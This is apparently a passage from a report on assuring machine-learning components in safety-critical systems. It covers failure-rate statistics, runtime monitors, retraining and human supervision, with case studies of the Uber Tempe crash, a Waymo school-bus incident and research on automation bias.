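n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2

The team needs to test the detector on 2,995 approaches, or about 3,000. If it handles them all without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% describes the test. A detector that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 times would wrongly pass one time in twenty, and a worse one would pass less often. It doesn't mean that this detector has a 95% chance of being safe. As a rough rule, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the target failure rate, so a target of one in a million takes about three million.

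If the team wants to allow one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

With p = 0.001, a computer gives n as about 4,740.

The team has to choose its stopping rule before it starts testing. Suppose it plans to stop at 2,995 if there are no failures, but after one failure it continues to 4,740. A detector with p = 0.001 then has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the team retrains the detector after the failure, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier successes belong to a different network.

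### Why 3,000 frames from 30 drives are not 3,000 trials

Suppose instead that the team records 30 drives, takes 100 frames from each and finds no failures. These 3,000 frames provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would, because frames from the same drive share a road, a sky and a camera. If dirt on the lens hides the sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next.

In the extreme case, all the frames in a drive succeed or fail together, and the team has only 30 trials. Solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.095. The team could claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10, which is nearly a hundred times weaker than the claim it hoped to make.

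The truth usually lies in between. Survey statisticians use an approximation for the effective number of trials:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between frames in the same drive, from 0 for unrelated frames to 1 for frames that always agree. Even with ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 frames give only about as much information as 275 independent trials, and the team can claim a failure rate below roughly 1 in 90. Because the team saw no failures, it can't tell from its own data how failures cluster, so the cautious choice is to count drives instead of frames. The 30 drives may not be independent either, since they may all come from the same city and the same week of good weather.

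Testers of hand-coded software often report how many cases they ran. For a learned component, a video archive can supply an enormous number of cases with almost no effort, so the engineer has to ask how many separate chances to fail the data contain.

The result also covers only the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose all 3,000 approaches were independent, successful and made in clear weather, but in service one approach in ten is in fog, where the detector misses 2% of signs. Even if the detector never fails in clear weather, its overall failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 500. The 95% confidence no longer applies once the car leaves the tested operating domain.

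Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for Dstl, distinguish the uncertainty that a statistical method expresses from the possibility that its assumptions are wrong. They ask engineers to write "defeaters" into the safety case and answer them. A defeater may be a reason to think the claim false, such as a missed sign, or to stop trusting the argument, such as finding that all the frames came from 30 drives. They say that calculating overall confidence from such doubts is very much a research topic, so an engineer shouldn't present the 95% as the confidence anyone should have in the component.

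### Moving the model into the car

In the sixth stage, the engineer lists what the safety case assumes about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and surroundings, checks those assumptions, and tests the component in place. In the example, the team trains the network with one software library, but the car's small computer needs a lighter one that stores the weights less precisely. This may make the detector worse, so the team reruns its verification tests on the car's hardware.

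Moving a learned component to a new processor can introduce small numerical differences that change how a borderline image is classified. A quick functional check might miss this, though an engineer used to recompiling programs might settle for one. SCSC adds that some graphics processors can give varying results even when the algorithm has no random element.

### What monitors and fallbacks can do

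SCSC expects even the best learned component to make errors orders of magnitude more often than conventional safety-critical software, so the system around it has to tolerate those errors. SCSC sketches three designs for such a system.

In the simplest design, a checker written in ordinary code inspects each output and reruns the network if the output is implausible. The hard part is writing a checker that catches dangerous outputs without also blocking useful ones.

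Another design has several networks vote. If two networks each fail once in 1,000 trials and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that makes both fail, they fail together about once in 10,000. Networks trained on much of the same data may well have such causes of failure in common.

In the third design, a simple conventional program runs beside the network, and a switch transfers control to it when the network's output looks unsafe. The program may perform poorly, but engineers know how to assure it, so much of the safety case can rely on it.

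Other monitors check the inputs. A basic one stores the highest and lowest value of each feature in the training data and flags anything outside that range. It can miss new combinations of familiar values. If the training images include bright clear days and dark foggy ones, a bright foggy day is within the range for both brightness and fog, although the network has never trained on one. More elaborate monitors measure the distance to the nearest training example, or compare the answers of several networks. All of them need a threshold, and a team that tightens it to catch more strange inputs will also get more false alarms.

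A neural network that misses a road sign doesn't crash or raise an error, which may surprise an engineer used to hand-coded software. Its confidence score is a poor substitute for an alarm, because a network can give a wrong answer a high score. A monitor in service has no correct answer to compare the output with, so it can only look for signs of trouble, such as a disagreement between the camera and a map.

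When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe state to fall back to. SCSC notes that a stationary car is not safe in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. Handing over to a person is another fallback, but it depends on how well people supervise machines. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that six UK regulatory and assurance bodies expect a safety case to cover fallback modes as well as normal ones, state its assumptions, and include tests which show that the AI and the safety system are independent. A detector and a monitor that share a camera would fail such a test, because mud on the lens would affect both.

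There is some practical evidence that monitors work. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robot arm for collecting space debris, in which researchers deliberately introduced faults and the monitors detected them. The experiments also showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of real hardware. Faults that engineers choose are easier to detect than faults nobody thought of, so these results don't show how well a monitor would perform in service.

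### What explanation tools can add

An explanation tool is meant to show why a network gave a particular answer. Some tools highlight the parts of the image that influenced the answer most. Others fit a simpler, readable model to the network's behaviour around one input. Both kinds can help an engineer find a shortcut. If the highlighted area is the hedge behind the stop sign, the team should test the network on stop signs without hedges.

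SCSC points out that explaining even a large number of cases doesn't explain the network's behaviour in general, because its response to a new input may not follow from its responses to old ones. It is better to use a convincing picture to suggest another test, though an engineer used to reading code may treat it as a trace through the program.

Explanations can change the data a learned component receives. SCSC gives the example of doctors who learn that the word "unusual" in their notes strongly affects a diagnostic program. They may then write differently, so the program receives notes unlike those it was trained on.

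Explanations are also useful after accidents, but only if the system has kept enough information to reconstruct what happened. SCSC suggests that teams treat surprises during testing as practice incidents and check whether they can investigate them from the records.

### Why retraining reopens the safety case

Retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, so a team can't treat it like a patch to one line of code. Parts of the safety case still apply, including the hazards and perhaps most of the data. But new data need the third-stage checks, and new weights need new results from training, verification and deployment. The 3,000 clean trials tested the old network. SCSC accepts that tests of an earlier version give some confidence in a later one, but says this confidence declines as versions accumulate.

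An update can improve a network's average score and still introduce dangerous failures. Suppose the old network missed 50 signs out of 10,000 and the new one misses 30. If the old network found 20 of those 30, the update has introduced 20 new failures, and they might all be at one dangerous kind of junction. The engineer therefore has to compare the two networks case by case. SCSC recommends testing every update on a fixed set of situations, with a minimum performance required for each. Rare situations are harder to check because the tests may contain too few of them. For these, the team needs a written argument that the benefit in common situations justifies the risk.

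Engineers also need to control how updates are installed. A car might accept an update only when it is parked and empty, and keep the previous version in case the new one fails to install. But if the update was meant to fix a serious flaw, returning to the old version restores the flaw, so the system also needs a safe state to wait in. SCSC adds that several small updates may together change a system enough for its users to need new training.

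A safety case may need revising even when the network hasn't changed. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. While it was in use, a hazard emerged that the designers hadn't identified. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The team had to revisit the hazard analysis behind the first stage. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether the requirements are still right, as well as whether the component meets them.

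### What remains unsolved

Engineers have applied AMLAS to pedestrian braking, sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and cancer diagnosis, which shows that it is usable. Paterson and colleagues don't report whether components assured this way fail less often, and their further evaluation will be qualitative. They also leave open how to set precise measures for safety, how to justify the properties they require of data, and how to build monitors that keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

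Those gaps affect every stage. An engineer can follow AMLAS correctly and still have no agreed way to show that 0.90 was the right score or 1,728 combinations the right ones. The method requires a justification, but how good it is depends on the people who write and challenge it.

Farrell and colleagues, reporting in June 2026 on their 2024 workshop, find similar problems across the field. Researchers have made progress in proving properties of individual networks, but turning those proofs into guarantees about a whole system remains an open problem. Nobody has settled how many tests are enough in a changing environment, or how to combine proofs, simulations and road trials into one measure of confidence. Results from a model or simulator may not hold for the physical machine.

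Some requirements are hard even to write down. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, a system might mistake a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A requirement about recognising people wouldn't necessarily capture this error, because the detector has found the shape of a person. The workshop's roadmap places standard templates for evidence within ten years, and systems that verify themselves more than twenty years away. These timelines are the hopes of about thirty specialists, not forecasts from data.

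AMLAS is also limited mainly to networks that learn from labelled examples before release. Paterson and colleagues place generative models, such as large language models, outside its main focus. Even the first stage would be difficult for a general-purpose model of that kind, because a team can't list the ways a component might cause harm without being able to say what it is for.

The table gives the knowledge and skill that each task calls for, as far as one can infer them from AMLAS and SCSC's objectives.

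| Task | Knowledge | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | The system's hazards, its surroundings and how other parts use the component's output | Turning a tolerable number of accidents or misses into a limit for one component |
| Write the requirements | What each performance score measures and leaves out | Showing that a score on images meets a requirement on the road |
| Build the data sets | The application, sources of bias and how labelling goes wrong | Finding gaps, bad labels and duplicates, and keeping the three data sets apart |
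| Train and choose a model | Overfitting, leakage, shortcuts and the role of chance | Spotting a suspiciously good result and recording the reasons for a choice |
| Verify the model | The limits of code coverage and of mathematical proof | Devising realistic cases that are likely to make the model fail |
| Estimate a failure rate | Probability, confidence, independence and sampling | Defining a trial, fixing the test rule in advance and counting separate chances to fail |
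| Deploy the model | The target hardware, its libraries and its numerical precision | Checking assumptions and repeating tests on the real equipment |
| Design monitors and fallbacks | Shared causes of failure, false alarms and what counts as a safe state | Setting thresholds and testing the whole chain from alarm to safe state |
| Use explanation tools | What a tool can reveal about one output, and why that doesn't generalise | Turning an explanation into a new test |
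| Control retraining | Which evidence belongs to which version | Comparing versions case by case and deciding which parts of the safety case to redo |

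## What must the people who supervise a system in use be able to do?

Even when a team has tested a learned component thoroughly, the safety case often relies on a person to step in when the component goes wrong. That person may be a driver, a remote operator watching a camera feed, or someone in a control room who monitors a whole fleet. Maintainers and emergency crews are not supervisors in the same sense, but they also have to control the machine, if only to keep it still while they work beside it.

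### Seven steps

Supervision can be divided into seven steps. No standard sets out this list, and the knowledge and skill beside each step are inferences from what that step requires.

| Step | Knowledge | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Know the current mode | What the machine controls in each mode, what changes the mode, and which protections each mode turns off | Checking the mode instead of assuming it |
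| Track the situation | Which hazards are common in this place and how they usually move | Scanning steadily through long periods when nothing happens |
| Notice a departure from expected behaviour | How the machine normally behaves and where it tends to fail | Predicting its next move and spotting when that move doesn't come |
| Decide whether to act | How much time is left, and what harm an unnecessary intervention could do | Judging quickly from incomplete information |
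| Take over | Which controls work, and which commands the machine may refuse | Braking, steering or instructing correctly under pressure |
| Hand back | The conditions in which the machine may operate | Confirming that those conditions hold and that the machine has control |
| Report | What engineers need in order to reconstruct the event | Recording it promptly without neglecting the road |

Tracking the situation gives the supervisor situational awareness, which means knowing what is nearby, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. All the later steps depend on this awareness.

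The steps can be detailed, as they were for a test car that Uber ran in Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the controls. The operator switched on automated driving by pulling up a red knob and pressing a silver button. Braking, steering, accelerating or pushing the knob down switched it off. The software could also disengage by itself, with an early warning at the edge of its mapped route or a sudden one if a sensor failed. It would not engage away from that route, but the operator had to judge the weather, because Uber did not allow automated driving in heavy rain or snow.

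The mode also determined which protections were active. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but Uber's design turned it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber expected the operator to step in during an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. After taking over, the operator had ten seconds to press one of two icons on a tablet, "Critical" for a possible hazard or "Autonomy" for odd behaviour in a harmless situation.

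On the evening of 18 March 2018, an operator in Tempe went through several of these steps in 13 seconds. An alert warned that automated driving was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and re-engaged the system. Nineteen minutes later, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

### The crash in Tempe

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by street lights, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 mph. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road.

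The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm and to give the operator time to take control. But it sounded no warning when that second began. When the second ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left.

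The operator looked down about six seconds before impact, towards a phone streaming a television show. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Over the trip, she looked down at the same place for 34% of the time the car was moving. One of those looks, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it seems to be working well. Other contributing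 factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's light regulation of testing.

### Which of these failures could training have prevented?

The operator already knew how to do the job. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and covered the system's limitations, emergency handling and the duty to keep hands and feet near the controls. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. Uber prohibited phone use and could dismiss operators for it.

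A course on distraction, like the one Uber introduced after the crash, might have persuaded the operator to put the phone away, but it is less clear that any course could keep someone watching the road for hours while the car drives correctly. The NTSB concludes from earlier research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. In *What can we learn from Automated Vehicle collisions?*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues examined five crashes and concluded that the automation left drivers with too little to do, which made them worse at watching both the car and the road. They recommend broad driver training, but drivers would still have too little to do after being trained.

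Training operators could not have fixed the design. Uber's software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber used motorised dummies to teach its operators to expect this. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of her movement. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Uber had disabled the Volvo system because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands, but it solved both problems after the crash.

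Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then made a separate decision to give both jobs to one person, arguing that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change would let it run more cars. With a colleague in the car, it would have been harder for the operator to stream a television show. The NTSB points out that a second person can also spot hazards and remind the first to keep watching.

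Managers could also have discovered the problem. A camera faced the operator in every car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, Uber identified 18 operators who had used phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. Uber had no dedicated safety manager at the time.

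Training could therefore have helped most if Uber had given it to its engineers and managers. Engineers who understood how quickly attention fades would have been less likely to rely on an operator as the main safeguard in an emergency without having the car warn them. Managers who understood this would have had good reason to keep the second operator and check the recordings. To limit the consequences of lapses in attention, Uber put two people in each car when it resumed testing, capped time in the driver's seat at four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in that seat looks away for several seconds.

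### From a task to a training need

Training still matters for the parts of the job that people do not already know, and an organisation needs a way to find those parts. In *A new approach for Training Needs Analysis*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues at Southampton (2023) did this for drivers of one automated car in one scenario on UK roads. They began with hierarchical task analysis, which divides an overall goal into tasks, then sub-tasks, then small operations. They divided safe use of the car into 7 main tasks, 26 sub-tasks and 2,428 operations.

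The researchers then worked out the knowledge, skills and attitudes that the work required, guided by six themes from earlier research on driver training. Attitudes here are roughly equivalent to behaviours in the British three-part scheme. The researchers identified more than 100 training needs, far fewer than the number of operations, presumably because one piece of knowledge can apply to many operations.

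An invented example shows how the derivation works. Suppose the task is to respond when the car signals the driver to take over. One sub-task is to check the traffic before steering, and one operation within it is to look in the right-hand mirror. The driver needs to know that the signal doesn't mean the next lane is clear. The skill is to work out where the traffic is within a few seconds, after a period of not steering. The attitude is a willingness to check even while an alarm is sounding. The resulting training need is for drivers to practise checking their mirrors during an urgent takeover. An instructor could teach this in a simulator and test it by putting a motorcycle beside the car.

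Merriman and colleagues found more tasks and training needs than earlier analyses that used knowledge, skills and attitudes alone. Their longer list is more complete, but it does not prove that drivers trained from it will be safer. The study does show that a team can derive training needs for a learned system when the job is narrow enough. Most of the York demonstrator projects failed to do this.

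Some researchers have tested training. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, report that online training improved drivers' behaviour and their mental models, meaning their understanding of what the car can do and when. They chose a car in which the driver still has to do some of the monitoring. The RAC Foundation's *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* introduces CHAT ("CHeck, Assess and Takeover"), a routine for when the driver takes over from the car, and reports a simulator study of it.

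A task analysis of the Tempe operator's job would have included "watch the road", which Uber had already taught. Task analysis identifies what to teach, but someone still has to ask whether a trained person can keep doing it throughout a shift.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

People help driverless taxis from a distance. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice while the software keeps driving.

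An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how much influence a remote assistant can have. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on the morning of 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The software sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. There was no crash.

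The car had correctly stopped. The agent's answer in effect gave it permission to go, although the task looked like recognising a picture. An agent in this role needs to know what the car will do with each answer, what local law says about school buses, and when the picture is too poor to support an answer. The agent also has less context than a driver in the car, who has followed the road up to that moment. The agent joins partway through and has to build situational awareness from a camera feed.

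It is too early to blame the agent's training, because the NTSB has published only preliminary findings, which do not describe what the agent could see. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so people at the scene broke the law too.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes the job more broadly, based on letters to seven US companies in 2026. All seven refused to say how often their cars need help. About half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office argues that this is risky because road rules differ. That is reasonable, but differing road rules can't explain an error by an agent in Michigan.

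The report also criticises network delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. Delay probably mattered little when a car was waiting behind a stop line for an answer, as long as the agent's picture was reasonably recent. It matters more when remote staff drive the car, which Tesla allows at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla gave no figures for its delay.

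All seven companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software followed such advice in Austin. McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, describe the opposite case, in which a remote operator mistakenly steers a vehicle towards an obstacle and the vehicle's avoidance software overrides the command. That would be welcome, but the same software might also override an operator who is trying to prevent an accident. At some sites, a remote control centre, a handheld controller and the machine's own software may all be able to issue commands. McDermid and Parsons therefore want written rules that require operators to establish the machine's situation before they command it. Operators also need to know which of their commands the machine can reject.

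As in Tempe, the operator did not make some of the important decisions in Austin. Waymo had told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after earlier school-bus violations. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the school district had asked the company to stop running its cars while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson said Waymo refused. Waymo says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers and that none of the violations involved a collision. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

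### When the whole fleet needs help

Control-room staff have to decide which vehicle to attend to first. This is manageable when vehicles run into trouble one at a time, but a shared cause can stop many at once. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that hundreds of cars stalled and that they blocked emergency vehicles. Staff need to practise setting priorities in such an event, and managers need enough staff for the worst hour.

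The job also includes talking to people at the scene. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica in 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. At Bot Auto, which runs driverless trucks, remote assistants can tell an officer what a truck is carrying, switch on its hazard lights or help shut it down at the officer's direction. The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* reports the company's argument that this work requires fluent English and familiarity with US emergency procedures.

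### Working beside the machine

Maintainers have different priorities. A technician who cleans a sensor or changes a battery mainly needs to be certain that the machine will not start moving. McDermid and Parsons call this isolating autonomy, which means putting the machine fully under local control and verifying that its autonomous functions are off. The technician must know how to isolate the machine and confirm that it is isolated, and must do both every time, even for a two-minute job. Designers must also build the machine to support this procedure, for instance by making it report that isolation has worked.

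Isolation is one of several changes that McDermid and Parsons propose to a site's safety management system, the policies, procedures and habits an organisation uses to keep its work safe. They assume that the site, such as a factory or a university campus, already has such a system and needs to add to it when an autonomous machine arrives.

Staff also need to keep up with software updates. A supplier can send an update over the air, and the machine may behave differently the next day. A forklift driver who has learned that a robot always gives way at a certain corner may then be wrong. McDermid and Parsons recommend regular briefings on what has changed and which functions are active, with a test area on site where necessary. If a fleet receives updates in stages, two identical-looking robots may behave differently, so staff would also need a way to tell them apart.

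Staff also need a way to report odd behaviour and find out what changed as a result. After an incident, someone has to preserve the software version, settings and data of both the machine and the site's equipment, because a routine update or new recording could overwrite the evidence. McDermid and Parsons expect people to forget procedures and sometimes to misuse the machine, for example by "playing chicken" with a vehicle. They recommend training and warnings, with disciplinary action where appropriate. They also expect some staff to feel threatened by a machine that takes over their duties, so they suggest support and retraining.

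These are proposals from two safety specialists rather than trial results. McDermid and Parsons acknowledge that the additions may conflict with existing procedures, and recommend a full review of the safety management system once the additions are in place.

### Emergency crews

Firefighters and police officers may have to deal with a driverless vehicle they have never seen before. School Bus Fleet reports that an officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator told developers it had found a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency responders, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

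Crews can't take a three-week course on every company's vehicles, so they need a few skills that work on all of them: reaching a person at the company, stopping the vehicle, confirming that it will stay stopped, and moving it. Since July 2026, California has required operators of driverless cars to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and to fit each car with a two-way voice link. From July 2028, operators will also have to send technicians who can move or tow a stranded car. The state will offer police officers optional training on these vehicles.

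McDermid and Parsons suggest that fire crews may need independent verification that a car is off before they reach under it to free someone, even if a person on the phone has assured them that it is.

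## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The driver, the remote agent and the control-room operator all have to notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists were studying how well people do this long before machine learning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and connects complacency with bias, two problems that researchers had usually treated separately.

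Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, which Uber failed to guard against in Tempe. Parasuraman and Manzey find that it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to overlook problems that a machine fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. For example, a radiologist might miss a tumour because the software didn't mark it, or report one because the software marked a harmless shadow.

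Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This suggests that a course may not solve the problem, although the machines in those experiments were much simpler than today's.

### Hits and false alarms

An overseer has to tell right outputs from wrong ones on imperfect evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error, given the same evidence. A plain accuracy figure combines the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach and lists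 what can stop people noticing the relevant cues, including badly designed interfaces and too little time, attention, motivation or training.

Two rates describe how well an overseer catches a machine's mistakes. The hit rate is the share of the machine's wrong decisions that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its right decisions that the overseer overrides.

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer who catches 70% of the wrong decisions and overrides 5% of the right ones would catch 70 mistakes but also override 495 correct decisions.

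| | Machine wrong (100) | Machine right (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer overrides | 70 | 495 |
| Overseer accepts | 30 | 9,405 |

The overseer makes 565 overrides, of which only 70 (12%) are justified. If every override reverses the outcome, the overseer corrects 70 errors and creates 495. With the 30 errors the overseer missed, the total is 525, compared with 100 if the machine had decided alone.

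Oversight reduces errors only if it corrects more than it creates. If e is the machine's error rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, that means:

h × e > f × (1 − e)

f < h × e ÷ (1 − e) = 0.70 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.0071

So this overseer has to keep false alarms below about 0.7%, or 70 mistaken overrides in 9,900 correct decisions. The limit tightens as the machine improves. If the machine made 10 errors in 10,000 decisions, the same overseer would have to keep false alarms below about 0.07%.

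Asking the overseer to be more cautious about overriding helps less than one might expect. Signal detection theory usually measures sensitivity as d′, the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after converting each to a position on a bell curve. For a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, d′ is 0.524 + 1.645, or about 2.17. Under the theory's standard assumptions, an overseer with that sensitivity who used the best threshold for overriding would catch only about 15 of the 100 errors and wrongly override about 7 right decisions. That leaves 92 errors, only slightly fewer than the 100 with no overseer. To do much better, the overseer needs better evidence or more skill at reading it.

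The number of errors changes if an override triggers a second check instead of reversing the decision. The second checker examines only the 565 flagged cases instead of all 10,000, and if they get every one right, only the 30 missed errors remain. Errors stay below 100 as long as the checker is right on more than about 88% of the flagged cases. This works when there is time for another opinion, as with a loan application or a biopsy, but not when a driver is about to hit someone.

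So far, every error has counted as equally harmful. If each of the machine's errors does 20 times as much harm as a mistaken override, the limit on false alarms rises from 0.7% to about 14%, and the overseer in the example is well worth having. Somebody therefore has to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is, relative to the other, before telling an overseer how readily to step in.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

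Few workplaces know what share of a machine's mistakes their overseers catch, because nobody has a list of the decisions that were wrong. Experimenters can measure this by using cases with known answers and choosing or planting the machine's errors.

The best-known example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The system suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

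| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures don't carry over directly to practice, since the AI was simulated and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. The figures also compare images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have read the same images unaided.

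In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with an AI product from the company Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 cases in which it had flagged a cancer that wasn't there. Readers caught a median of 71% of the missed cancers when unaided and 39% when using the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often with the tool.

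The tool's false flags did not harm readers' accuracy in the same way. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the falsely flagged cases, up from 21% when they read them unaided. This may be because a mark gives readers something specific to examine and dismiss, whereas nothing prompts them to look when there is no mark. But the readers always used the tool in the second round, so some of the change may come from having seen the cases before.

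In a smaller study, false marks by the AI misled only the less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan clean 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only 7 times out of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 with or without the AI.

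In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The paper reports the 38 as a 7% rate of automation bias. That rate looks mild beside the mammography results partly because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and in those cases the advice couldn't have led an expert to abandon a correct answer.

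### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. To test this, researchers have to compare the outcomes of a person working with the machine against those of the machine alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did clearly better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options.

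The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at both. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and working with the AI raised this to 69%, still below the AI alone. People alone were 81% accurate at classifying birds, and working with the AI raised this to 90%. The difference probably arises because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine.

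By this reasoning, average accuracy becomes a weaker reason for oversight as machines overtake people, as they have on many tasks since these experiments. Organisations may still want an overseer to catch rare errors with terrible consequences, which barely affect average accuracy. The experiments also differ from much supervisory work. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, whereas a safety driver has to interrupt a machine that is already acting.

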